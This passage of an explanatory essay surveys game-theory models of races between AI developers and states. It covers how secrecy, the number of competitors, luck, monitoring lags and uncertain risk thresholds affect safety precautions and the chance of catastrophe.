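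A team that knows its own capability x but not the others' chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1. Strong teams are careful because they expect to win anyway, and weak teams take risks because they have little chance otherwise. Dropping all precautions can make up for any shortfall in capability when µ is 1, but often cannot when µ is 4. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of catastrophe at an enmity of 0.5.

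| Teams and range of capability | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, µ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, µ = 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 5 teams, µ = 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

Nobody can measure µ for the real AI industry, so only the pattern is informative. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and so does increasing enmity. If enmity doubles to 1, the risks in the first row become 50%, 67% and 67%.

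Risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. A team that doesn't know where it stands has no reason to think its position is desperate. Once each team knows its own capability, learning about the others' can lower or raise the risk. With two teams, this extra information lowers the risk from 56% to 42% when µ is 1, but raises it from 4.7% to 12% when µ is 4.

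This is because the winner is reckless only if it is weak when capabilities are private, but when they are public it is reckless if the runner-up is close behind, however strong both are. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The chance of that shrinks quickly as µ grows, and more quickly with more teams, which is why five teams are slightly safer than two in the bottom half of the private column. The chance of a close finish shrinks much more slowly as µ grows, and extra teams increase it.

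### Why disclosure calms some rivals and alarms others

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the enmity and the trade-off between safety and speed, but limit the race to two states and add luck. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each state has an even chance. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 5, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the state with the higher score always wins.

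Decisiveness is low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, and high when a new technology is the next version of an existing one. If the next large advance in AI needs only more chips and known methods, the developer with the most chips can be fairly sure of getting there first, but if it needs a new idea, a developer that is behind may find it first.

When luck plays a larger part in who wins, states take more precautions, because cutting corners does less to improve their chances. The payoff formula used by Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that two states that know they are exactly equal choose a safety level of 2/(me), where e is enmity and a higher m means that luck matters less. At an enmity of 0.9, that level is 0.44 if m is 5 and 0.11 if m is 20, and both states take full precautions if m is below about 2.2. Luck also raises the risk by letting the less careful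 laggard win more often, but the added precautions outweigh this in most of the cases the researchers examine.

When states disclose their capabilities, they find out how far apart they are. If the gap is wide, the laggard learns that cutting corners on safety would not let it catch up, and the leader learns that it can be careful and still win. If the gap is narrow, both learn that sacrificing a little safety could decide the race, so both do it. Secrecy reduces this danger between near-equals, because they don't discover how close they are. When the gap is wide, however, secrecy adds danger, because a state that suspects it is behind takes risks even when disclosure would have shown that it was ahead or had no chance.

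Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (m). In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public capabilities make the race more dangerous than private ones when m is above about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Below that level, they make it safer. The warning about information in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore applies mostly to the last stretch of a race, when everyone can see what remains to be done.

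Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four cases from the Cold War:

| | Rival close | Rival far ahead, or believed to be |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret capabilities** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for long-range missiles: high risk |
| **Public capabilities** | Space race: high risk | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed the world a real and narrow Soviet lead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990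 and did not set off a race. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states without nuclear weapons accept that they are far behind and take help with civilian nuclear power instead.

The cases fit the model only loosely. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, well after it knew it was ahead, although the model predicts that a state with a wide and visible lead will relax. South Africa was also never close to the superpowers in nuclear technology. The history of the atomic bomb better matches what Emery-Xu and colleagues write about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast roughly when they would have a bomb, and secrecy and haste followed.

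A wide lead may also fail to restrain a laggard that is hostile and capable enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy risky technologies, and in it a laggard holds back until it catches up only if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a similar finding by Stafford and colleagues from 2021 that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. This resembles the case that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which the leader slows down and the laggard does not.

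The loser of a race can also cause a catastrophe, for instance by testing a dangerous system before the race is over. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety depend partly on the loser's precautions. Each state then gets less protection from its own precautions and is more tempted to rely on the other's. When neither state knows its capability and both states' precautions count equally, safety at an enmity of 0.9 is 55% of what it would be if only the winner's precautions mattered, provided that level was below the maximum. Even a government that greatly fears a catastrophe will lower its own safety when it faces a rival that fears one less.

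The information in these models is about what rivals are able to do. The models leave out verification, which checks what rivals are actually doing, because they include no agreement to verify. Publishing capability test results could therefore make a close race worse, even if having rivals inspect each other's safety work would make it better.

### One pool of resources, many firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, an economics working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models a race between firms rather than states. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. The industry's total resources are fixed. In the model, dividing them among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when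 it does.

In a simple model of the race, a firm's chance of being first equals its share of the industry's total speed. With n equally fast firms and a given total speed, the chance a firm gains from a little extra speed is proportional to 1 − 1/n. This factor is zero for a firm without rivals, which has nobody to take a share from. It is 0.5 for one of two firms and 0.9 for one of ten, because rivals then account for 90% of the industry's speed. As the number of firms grows, each firm's own safety work also protects it less often, because another firm is more likely to win.

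Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size at which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms race even above that size. For example, suppose success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, and every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe. If two firms race and the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the winner expects to gain 4. If six firms race and the risk rises to 40%, the winner expects to lose 2, but a firm that lets another win at the same risk expects to lose 8, so it keeps racing.

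Tan calls this trap the suicide region, but in his model it depends on the size of the prize and of the danger. Here the number of competitors can lead an industry into it. The trap could also explain why the heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe while building the technology. Bueno de Mesquita argues in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where he is dean, that such firms may sincerely want industry-wide rules, since common limits would relieve the pressure to keep pace. That is plausible, although a firm that wanted to keep out new competitors might ask for the same rules.

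Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the industry is above the critical size. In a smaller industry, each firm can spend some of the extra resources on safety, and the risk can fall, while in a larger one the risk rises. A limit on chips might therefore reduce the danger among many developers but increase it among three or four, so a government would need to know which case applied to its industry.

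If one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, the others slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. As in a stag hunt, each firm hurries partly because its rivals do. But even if the firms trusted each other, they would still race faster than is best for all of them, because being first is worth a great deal.

### Are fewer competitors safer?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the clearest support for the view that more competitors raise the risk, as long as the pool of resources stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues mostly agree, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In the table above, going from five teams to two under those conditions raises the risk from 4.0% to 4.7%, an increase too small to be much of a reason to want more competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues can't answer the question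 directly because their model has only two states, but their results suggest that the distance between the top two competitors matters as much as the number behind them.

A merger between teams leaves fewer competitors but can also shrink the lead, and these changes can have opposite effects on safety. Suppose a third team, with a capability of 0.5, joins the runner-up in the earlier example and lifts it from 0.6 to 0.9. The lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, and the leader cuts its safety from 0.5 to about 0.13. If the third team had joined the leader instead, the lead would have grown and the race would have become safer. Armstrong and colleagues miss this because they draw capabilities from the same range however many teams there are. Advice to reduce the number of developers is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which ones should combine. A separate objection is that a cartel would harm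 customers.

A sole developer would also be less careful than these models suggest. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team without rivals has no reason to cut its precautions, because speed only helps a team win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience for the gains, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. Removing every rival ends the contest, but a monopolist would still want its profits soon, and most of the damage from a catastrophe would still fall on people outside the company.

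### What a single choice leaves out

In all of these models, developers choose only once. They cannot match a rival's recklessness or restraint in a later round, so they cannot use the conditional rule that can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This biases the models against restraint and is part of the reason equal teams can end up with no precautions at all.

The models also treat as fixed much that developers and governments decide, and Emery-Xu and colleagues list several examples. States can influence what they and their rivals know by staging public tests or spying. They can also spend more or stay out of the race, and most states have never tried to build a nuclear weapon. Decisiveness can change during a race, as it did with the atomic bomb, so a rule of openness that helps early on could become dangerous near the end.

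Knowledge about safety doesn't grow in these models either. A team can only choose how many of the existing precautions to apply, and it gains nothing by waiting for better ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead lets two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the leading system is ahead of that research, so a firm that pauses gives the research time to catch up. But the firms have to keep the pause going, which is harder if they can hide what they have built.

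## Races that unfold over time

AI developers can change their speed after seeing what their rivals release, so a developer tempted to race has to consider how the others will respond. Fear of that response may hold back a developer that would race if its rivals could not react.

### The threat to race forever

In the earlier example, the prize is 10 and L = 20, which gives T = 7, R = 5 and P = 1.25. In a single round this is a prisoner's dilemma, and a player gains 2 by racing against a partner that holds back. Now suppose the players repeat this choice over many rounds, and both follow the conditional rule of holding back until the other races, then racing in every later round. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. It is low if the player is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

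A player that keeps to restraint gets 5 in every round, which is worth 5/(1 − δ) in total. A player that breaks it gets 7 once and 1.25 in every later round, which is worth 7 + 1.25δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

which is 2/5.75, or about 0.35. (If a catastrophe also ended the game, instead of only costing 20, the threshold would be about 0.34.) The threat is believable because racing really is the best reply to a rival that races. It does have a weak spot, since after a breach both players would be better off forgiving it and starting again, and a player that expects forgiveness has less to fear.

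A round lasts as long as it takes to notice a breach and react. If a breach could stay secret for ten years, a player that gives each year 90% of the weight of the year before would give the next round about 35% of the weight of the current one (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), which is still enough for it to hold back. This result is far too optimistic for AI, because it assumes that the race never ends.

### When someone can win for good

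Suppose a lone racer has a chance f of winning outright before its rival can respond, and a winner then collects 7 in every round. Punishment now follows a breach only with probability 1 − f, so the threshold for δ rises to 0.35/(1 − f). At f = 50%, δ has to be at least 0.70. If f exceeds about 65%, no amount of patience is enough.

Restraint is even harder to sustain when both players know which round is the last. In a prisoner's dilemma, both race in that round because no later round remains in which to punish them. Since they will race then whatever happens, the threat of retaliation can't deter them in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This doesn't happen in a stag hunt, because mutual restraint is stable even in the last round. Real developers don't know which round is the last, which helps, but if they come to believe that the end is close, restraint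 that depended on repetition should weaken.

Most models of repeated games also leave out knowledge that accumulates. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, point out that once a leader is far enough ahead, a laggard can no longer race effectively, so its threat to race fades. This undermines any plan in which the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race. The leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was safely ahead, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal.

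### Keeping level with safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh finished in September 2026, models two firms that react to each other while their technology accumulates. At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, the level of capability that existing safety methods and institutions can cope with, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

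There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the leading firm is above it, a catastrophe may strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or probability of catastrophe per unit time, either stays constant or grows as the leading firm gets further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because a system already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety research catches up.

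A firm's profit is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Their profits grow at rate α − β if both race, but at only g(α − β) if both pace, moving along the threshold at speed g without risk. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth rate but exposes them to the hazard.

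The hazard can rise during a race, so the paper converts it into an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make an endless race starting from the threshold worth as much to the firms as the actual race. The main theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs. The right-hand column gives the ranges for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | Which behaviour is stable | Example |
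|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing | Above 1 |

"Stable" means that neither firm could gain by changing its own strategy, whatever the current capabilities and threshold. The upper cutoff is higher because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. When both firms slow from full speed to g, each loses some growth but gains from its rival's slower progress. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses (1 − g)α without that gain, so it will slow down only if the hazard is greater than that loss.

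With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two level firms at the threshold each expect about 0.40 per unit of current profit from pacing and 0.34 from racing, so both would rather pace. But in the paper's example, if a firm with a small lead slows down to let its rival catch up and the rival races anyway, the firm gives up its lead for a short period of safety and gets 0.3396 instead of 0.3448.

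The middle range is therefore a stag hunt. Below the lower cutoff, the firms are in deadlock because each earns more from a mutual race than from mutual pacing. The prisoner's dilemma disappears because each firm sees a breach as it happens and can respond at once, so no firm has time to profit from racing alone.

In this model's deadlock, the firms prefer an endless race to pacing without risk, even at a constant hazard of 0.45, which would lead to catastrophe after about 2.2 units of time on average. They prefer it because they would lose only their future profits in a catastrophe, and racing adds 0.5 to the growth rate of those profits, which slightly outweighs the hazard. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, a lower hazard would be enough to make them pace.

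Pacing has to work even when one firm is ahead of the other. In the equilibrium that supports it, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. Firms that are level move along the threshold together, or pause if they are somewhat above it. If they are too far above it, they race, because during a long pause they would lose a great deal of growth while their existing systems stayed dangerous. An agreement to pace is therefore much easier to start before capabilities are far ahead of safety.

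The threat to race forever can also sustain permanent pacing here. For a wider class of profit functions, and as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, it can do so if and only if both firms prefer pacing to a mutual race at every capability they will reach.

### Faster safety research and more patient firms

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.45, with α = 2 and β = 1 as before. When g is 0.5, only racing is stable. If g rises to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, so pacing becomes stable as well. At g = 0.8, the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.4, so constant racing is no longer stable.

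Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because firms that pace can move faster and give up less growth. It also makes racing less dangerous, since a racing firm pulls away from the threshold more slowly, but this effect is weaker under the paper's assumptions. Safety research alone may not prevent racing. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can survive even when safety research advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

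A firm's discount rate affects the cutoffs only if the hazard grows during the race. A patient firm then gives more weight to the dangerous later stages, which makes racing less attractive.

### Models that rivals cannot see

Developers use new systems internally before they release them, so a rival may not learn of a breach until months after it began. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a lag L between building a model and deploying it. (In the earlier examples, L stood for the loss from a catastrophe.) During the lag, the rival cannot see the model, and the model brings neither profit nor risk.

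A firm that secretly races builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap because both firms are moving at full speed. The firm that broke the agreement earns higher profits until a catastrophe strikes. If L is long enough, the extra profits outweigh everything it loses by setting off a race.

The paper's formula gives these limits for α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard:

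| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

The unit of time is arbitrary, but it can be related to profit growth. A racing firm whose rival stood still would raise its profit by about 70% in 0.27 units. So at a hazard of 0.75, pacing fails if a firm can make more progress than that in secret.

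With a longer lag, each firm would gain by racing even if it were certain that the other would pace, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. An inspector inside each company could fix this by reporting on models before their release, but trust in the other firm's good intentions could not. The 2026 proposals to pace development include evaluators of this kind. In the one-shot models, disclosure could make a close race more dangerous, but the firms in those models had no agreement that disclosure could help enforce.

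### Who stops first

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a harsher version of the problem, in which a firm that stops can never restart. Only further development creates danger, so everyone is safe once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that both are rational, they stop at or before a definite point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and no longer want to go on alone.

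This result can fail if a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped. The first firm to stop loses ground during the delay and remains exposed to the danger. An endless race can then be an equilibrium, even though it makes catastrophe certain.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other is of a type that will never stop. In their numerical example, safe profits are worth about 8.5 times as much as an endless race, so even a small chance that the rival is rational can be enough to make stopping worthwhile. Suppose each firm puts that chance at only about 8%. If news of a stop takes three units of time to arrive on average, two rational firms can agree on a date and both stop, although racing forever is also an equilibrium. If news takes one unit, only racing is stable. If it takes half a unit, a rational firm gains by stopping first.

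A modest improvement in monitoring can break an agreement to stop that very good monitoring would protect. When news is slow, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped spends a long time in danger, so it prefers to stop on the agreed date. Somewhat faster news makes waiting less dangerous, so each firm waits for the other, but the news is still too slow for either to risk stopping first. The effect appears only at intermediate levels of trust, and it depends on stopping being permanent, because a mistaken stop then does a firm much more harm than a pause it could reverse.

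### When the goal is near and when it is far

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) consider developers that copy whatever has worked for others instead of working out the best reply. Two developers at a time race through W steps towards a prize B. A developer that takes precautions pays a cost c at each step and moves at speed 1. One that ignores them pays nothing and moves at speed s, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. At every step, the two also split a market worth b in proportion to their speeds, except that a developer caught ignoring precautions gets nothing from the market in that step.

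The main examples use B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. If p is 60% and nobody is ever caught, the average payoffs per step are as follows.

| Distance to the goal | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 61 | 51 | 31 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1,000,000 steps | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Stag hunt |

The danger is the same in both rows, but the payoffs differ. When the goal is near, the prize is worth 100 per step and the market only 4, so a developer's payoff depends almost entirely on finishing first. When the goal is far off, the prize adds only 0.01 per step. Developers then get nearly all their payoff from their market share, and moving 50% faster no longer justifies a 60% chance of losing everything.

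Whether reciprocity works also depends on the length of the race. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers, each of which always takes precautions, never takes them, or takes them in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. In a race of a million rounds, the developer that copies loses ground in only one, so it gives up almost nothing by starting cautiously. In a short race it responds too late, because the reckless rival is already ahead and takes the whole prize. Copying works best when reckless developers are seldom caught. When they are caught often, always taking precautions works better, because a cautious developer picks up the market they lose, while one that copies them gets caught too.

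When the goal is near, Han and colleagues find two thresholds for the risk p. All developers are better off if everyone takes precautions when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% at s = 1.5. But precautions become the norm only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% at the same s. Between these thresholds, reckless developers win and others copy them, which leaves everyone worse off. In this range, the game is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about 67%. Above that it is a stag hunt in which recklessness is the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know what the others will do.

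Regulation helps when the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers take precautions anyway. Below 33%, enforcing precautions does harm by the model's measure. At a risk of 10%, a population that ignores precautions has an average payoff 35% higher than one that takes them. When the goal is far off, inspection can cause this harm. If reckless developers face a 50% chance of being caught at each step and a 10% risk of a setback, precautions become the norm and yield a payoff of about 1 per step, although universal recklessness would yield about 1.35. Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking in such cases.

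That advice doesn't apply to catastrophes, because the model measures welfare by the developers' average payoff, and the worst that can happen to any developer is to end up with nothing (L is zero in terms of the earlier example). If a setback also made every developer lose ten times the value of the prize, recklessness in a short race would be better for all of them only at a risk below about 1.6%, not 33%. Han and colleagues report that their near-goal results stay the same when the racers share the setback, but that is because a careful developer that is losing a short race has almost nothing left to lose in this model.

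Stafford and Trager object that the approach ignores strategic choice and relies on a kind of natural selection to eliminate unsafe developers. The objection is strong for catastrophes, because a population can't learn from an event that ends the game. Imitation is more plausible for everyday habits, such as how long to test a product, because companies do copy these from competitors that seem to be doing well.

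More competitors make the near-goal problem worse. In larger races, the range in which precautions become the norm disappears, because one reckless developer is enough to beat all the careful ones. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on networks, so that each competes only with its neighbours. On a grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the results barely change. When a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe development becomes much rarer in almost every case. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could concentrate on the well-connected minority. That may suit an industry of many firms in separate markets, but the few companies building the most advanced AI all compete with each other, which is close to a fully connected network, where this benefit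 disappears.

### Waiting to learn

Even without the threat of punishment, a developer can have a reason to wait, because it may know more next year. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, is about two states that gradually learn to handle a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the highest level of knowledge, it can deploy without any risk. Until then, a state that waits gains safety but may lose the race. A state may also deploy early to win before a careless rival causes a catastrophe.

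In this model, making a technology safer can raise the total risk. Suppose a leader and a laggard have an enmity of 0.3, meaning that losing the race is 30% as bad as a catastrophe. If each deployment of the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait and later use only the weaker version unless one has mastered the technology. Below about 17%, each deploys the most powerful version it can at every stage. An improvement that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a catastrophe more likely, because states that would have waited deploy the most powerful version instead. This reversal is less likely when enmity is high, since hostile states deploy dangerous versions anyway.

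This is consistent with the finding that faster safety research favours pacing. Developers have a reason to wait if they expect better safety methods, but less reason once those methods have made today's systems somewhat safer to build. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows the same effect. When g is 0.5 and the effective hazard falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the firms move from a game in which pacing is possible to one in which only racing is stable.

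Partial safety improvements are worth having if developers would deploy anyway. They are most likely to backfire when developers are holding back mainly because they fear the technology.

### A known danger, a fixed pace of safety and one rival

Several of these conclusions depend on both firms knowing the hazard. If one firm estimates the effective hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.4, with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, the second is in deadlock and both race, like the two governments that disagreed about the risk in an earlier example. Nobody can measure the safety threshold directly either. Firms that race past it without incident may conclude that it was higher than they thought, or that the hazard is low, and become harder to persuade.

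*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that safety research advances at speed g whatever the firms do. But AI companies do much of this research themselves, partly by studying their newest systems. If pacing deprived researchers of systems to study, g would fall. With a constant hazard of 0.45, a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 would make pacing unstable. If the companies instead moved staff from capabilities to safety, g would rise and pacing would become easier to sustain. People who disagree about a slowdown often disagree about which way it would move g, which cannot be determined from the model.

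A third assumption, that profits grow smoothly and nobody ever wins outright, favours restraint. In this model, a firm that falls behind earns less but can still race, so its threat to do so remains credible. If a system gave its owner a decisive advantage, the problem of f would return, and a breach might succeed before anyone could punish it.

Finally, each firm in the model has only one rival to watch. Fudenberg and Koh argue in *Racing to Ruin* that their result for firms that see each other perfectly extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows that the rest will notice and follow. This requires every firm to follow, so it is as fragile as a stag hunt that fails when a single hunter leaves. In a larger group, the threat to race forever also punishes every firm that kept the agreement for the breach of one.

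## Shared risk with many developers

With more developers, each bears a smaller share of the damage it does, and there are more parties that could break an agreement. The usual model is Hardin's shared pasture, but it is less obvious what the shared resource is in AI.

### What the developers share

*Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) defines a common-pool resource as one that is costly to keep people away from and where whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. The amount of catastrophe risk the world can bear roughly fits this definition. If people would tolerate at most a 5% chance of catastrophe, a developer that adds 1 percentage point leaves 4 for everyone else, and nobody can easily stop it.

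Users of a commons can also free-ride by not helping to maintain it. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI developers do this when they concentrate on preventing failures and neglect joint preparations for responding to them. A developer that funded such preparations would bear the cost, but everyone would benefit.

Public trust is another shared resource. One company's accident can turn customers and legislators against the whole industry. Trust resembles the grass on a common pasture more closely than risk does, because it can wear down gradually, people can see it declining, and it may grow back.

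A single AI system might cause a catastrophe, whereas adding one animal to a shared pasture cannot destroy it. Nine careful developers therefore cannot make up for a tenth that is reckless. The winner of the AI race might also be able to stop everyone else from competing, whereas grazing a pasture fastest does not give a herdsman ownership of it.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, adds that overfishing partly corrects itself. As the fish disappear, overfishing pays less, the damage becomes visible, and fleets can punish each other in later seasons. An AI lead doesn't shrink with use, and outsiders can't see a company's safety failures. The post concludes that the AI race will remain a prisoner's dilemma unless the racers come to believe they would probably lose control of what they build. This argument leaves out smaller accidents, which could give a visible warning,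 though nobody can count on them happening before a larger one.

### Five developers

Suppose that five developers each gain 1 by racing, that each racer adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, and that each developer would lose 50 in a catastrophe. A developer's decision to race raises its own expected loss by 0.5, so it still comes out 0.5 ahead. But the decision raises the five developers' combined expected loss by 2.5. If all five race, each gains 1 but has an expected loss of 2.5, which leaves it 1.5 worse off than if all five had paused.

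Racing is dominant as long as a developer's loss from a catastrophe would be less than 100, because the expected loss from the 1% risk it adds is then smaller than its gain of 1. Universal racing is worse than universal pausing if the loss is above 20, because the expected loss from the combined 5% risk is then greater than 1. The tragedy therefore holds for losses between 20 and 100. Below 20 the developers are in deadlock, and above 100 they are in harmony. With ten developers, the tragedy would begin at 10 instead of 20, and the upper limit would stay at 100.

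These figures count only the developers' own losses, so a race that suits all five could still do enormous harm to the public.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, lists five conditions for a tragedy of this kind and finds all of them in AI development. Dominance is the doubtful one, since it holds in the example partly because each racer adds the same risk no matter how many others are racing.

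Suppose instead that the first racer creates a risk of 2.5 percentage points and further racers add none. With a loss of 50, a developer that races gets −0.25 whatever the others do, because it earns 1 and has an expected loss of 1.25. A developer that pauses gets 0 if the other four also pause, but −1.25 if any of them races. This is a stag hunt, and pausing is the better choice only if a developer is more than 80% sure that all four others will pause.

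If each of the four rivals is 90% reliable and they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9⁴, or 66%. The developer therefore races, even though it has good reason to trust each of them. It would hold back only if each were about 95% reliable. Even 90% reliability is hard to sustain, because each rival can do the same calculation and decide to race too.

Much of the risk here arises because each rival can abandon restraint independently of the others. If the same inspectors monitored all four rivals, and the inspections worked with 90% probability, either all four would show restraint or none would. The chance that all of them do would then be 90%, which is enough. A common enforcer can therefore make restraint reasonable without making any single developer more reliable.

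### When voluntary agreements spread

An agreement would be sturdier if it could survive a few breaches. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), LaCroix and Mohseni model such agreements to find out when voluntary ethical principles for AI are likely to catch on. They cite a 2019 survey that found 84 documents containing such principles, but also a study in which ethical codes had almost no effect on how technology professionals behaved.

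In their model, 100 researchers or organisations form groups of up to 20. Each starts with an endowment of 1 and can give up a fraction c to comply with the principles. If enough members of a group comply, everyone in it keeps what they have left. If too few do, each member loses a fraction m with probability r. As in Han and colleagues' model, members tend to copy whoever is doing better.

Complying makes a difference only when the group is exactly one member short of the number required. Suppose c is 0.1, half the group must comply, and the expected loss from failure (r × m) is 0.5. In a group of five, three must comply, so a member is decisive if exactly two of the other four do. That happens at most 37.5% of the time, so compliance is worth up to 0.19, which is more than c. In a group of twenty, a member is decisive at most 18% of the time. Compliance is then worth at most 0.09, which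 is less than c, so it is never worthwhile.

Even in the group of five, compliance spreads only after about 24% of the population complies, and it levels off at about 76%. Beyond that point, a group will probably succeed without another member complying, so some members do better by leaving the work to the others.

LaCroix and Mohseni use the model to argue that agreements should place little burden on those who join and require few things at once. They also advise starting agreements in small groups that people enter by choice, where others can see them succeed. For a global recommendation that UNESCO was then drafting, they suggest letting each country fill in the details, which would in effect divide the world into smaller groups.

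The model assumes that only the group that failed suffers the loss, so a small group of careful laboratories can protect itself, and its success attracts imitators. This assumption is sensible for research standards or privacy, but it fits catastrophes poorly because a catastrophe harms the careful laboratories along with the careless one. Splitting developers into small groups then protects nobody. The model also assumes that everyone who agrees to comply does so, which rules out cheating.

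Because members respond to the danger as they perceive it, LaCroix and Mohseni think overstating it may do less harm than understating it. That could work once, but developers who found they had given up revenue over an exaggerated warning would probably discount the next one.

### A limit that nobody can see

In that model, every group knows how many members must comply, but AI developers don't know how much restraint is enough. That uncertainty can change the strategic game they face.

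Suppose five developers can safely run at a combined speed of 10 units, and any higher speed makes a catastrophe certain. Each developer gains 1 per unit of its own speed and loses 50 in a catastrophe. At a combined speed of exactly 10, nobody speeds up, because one more unit would bring a gain of 1 and a loss of 50. If the others are already well past the limit, the catastrophe will happen anyway, so a developer gains 1 from an extra unit and loses nothing more. The developers are in a stag hunt, and to avoid catastrophe they only need to agree on each one's speed and trust the others to keep to it.

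If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 110 units, one more unit adds only 1 percentage point of risk. Its developer expects to lose 0.5 from the added risk and gain 1 from the extra unit, so everyone speeds up. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the first five-developer example, but here it arises purely because the developers don't know where the limit is.

The economist Scott Barrett worked out this theory for climate change in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013). The paper models countries that can cut their emissions at a rising cost and that all suffer a large extra loss if their total cuts fall short of a threshold. In one example, 20 countries must cut 600 units between them. If the catastrophe would cost each country at least 50, the group is better off avoiding it. If the catastrophe would cost each at least 421, a country also gains by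 doing its share when the others do theirs, so a treaty only has to coordinate them. Between 50 and 421, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma.

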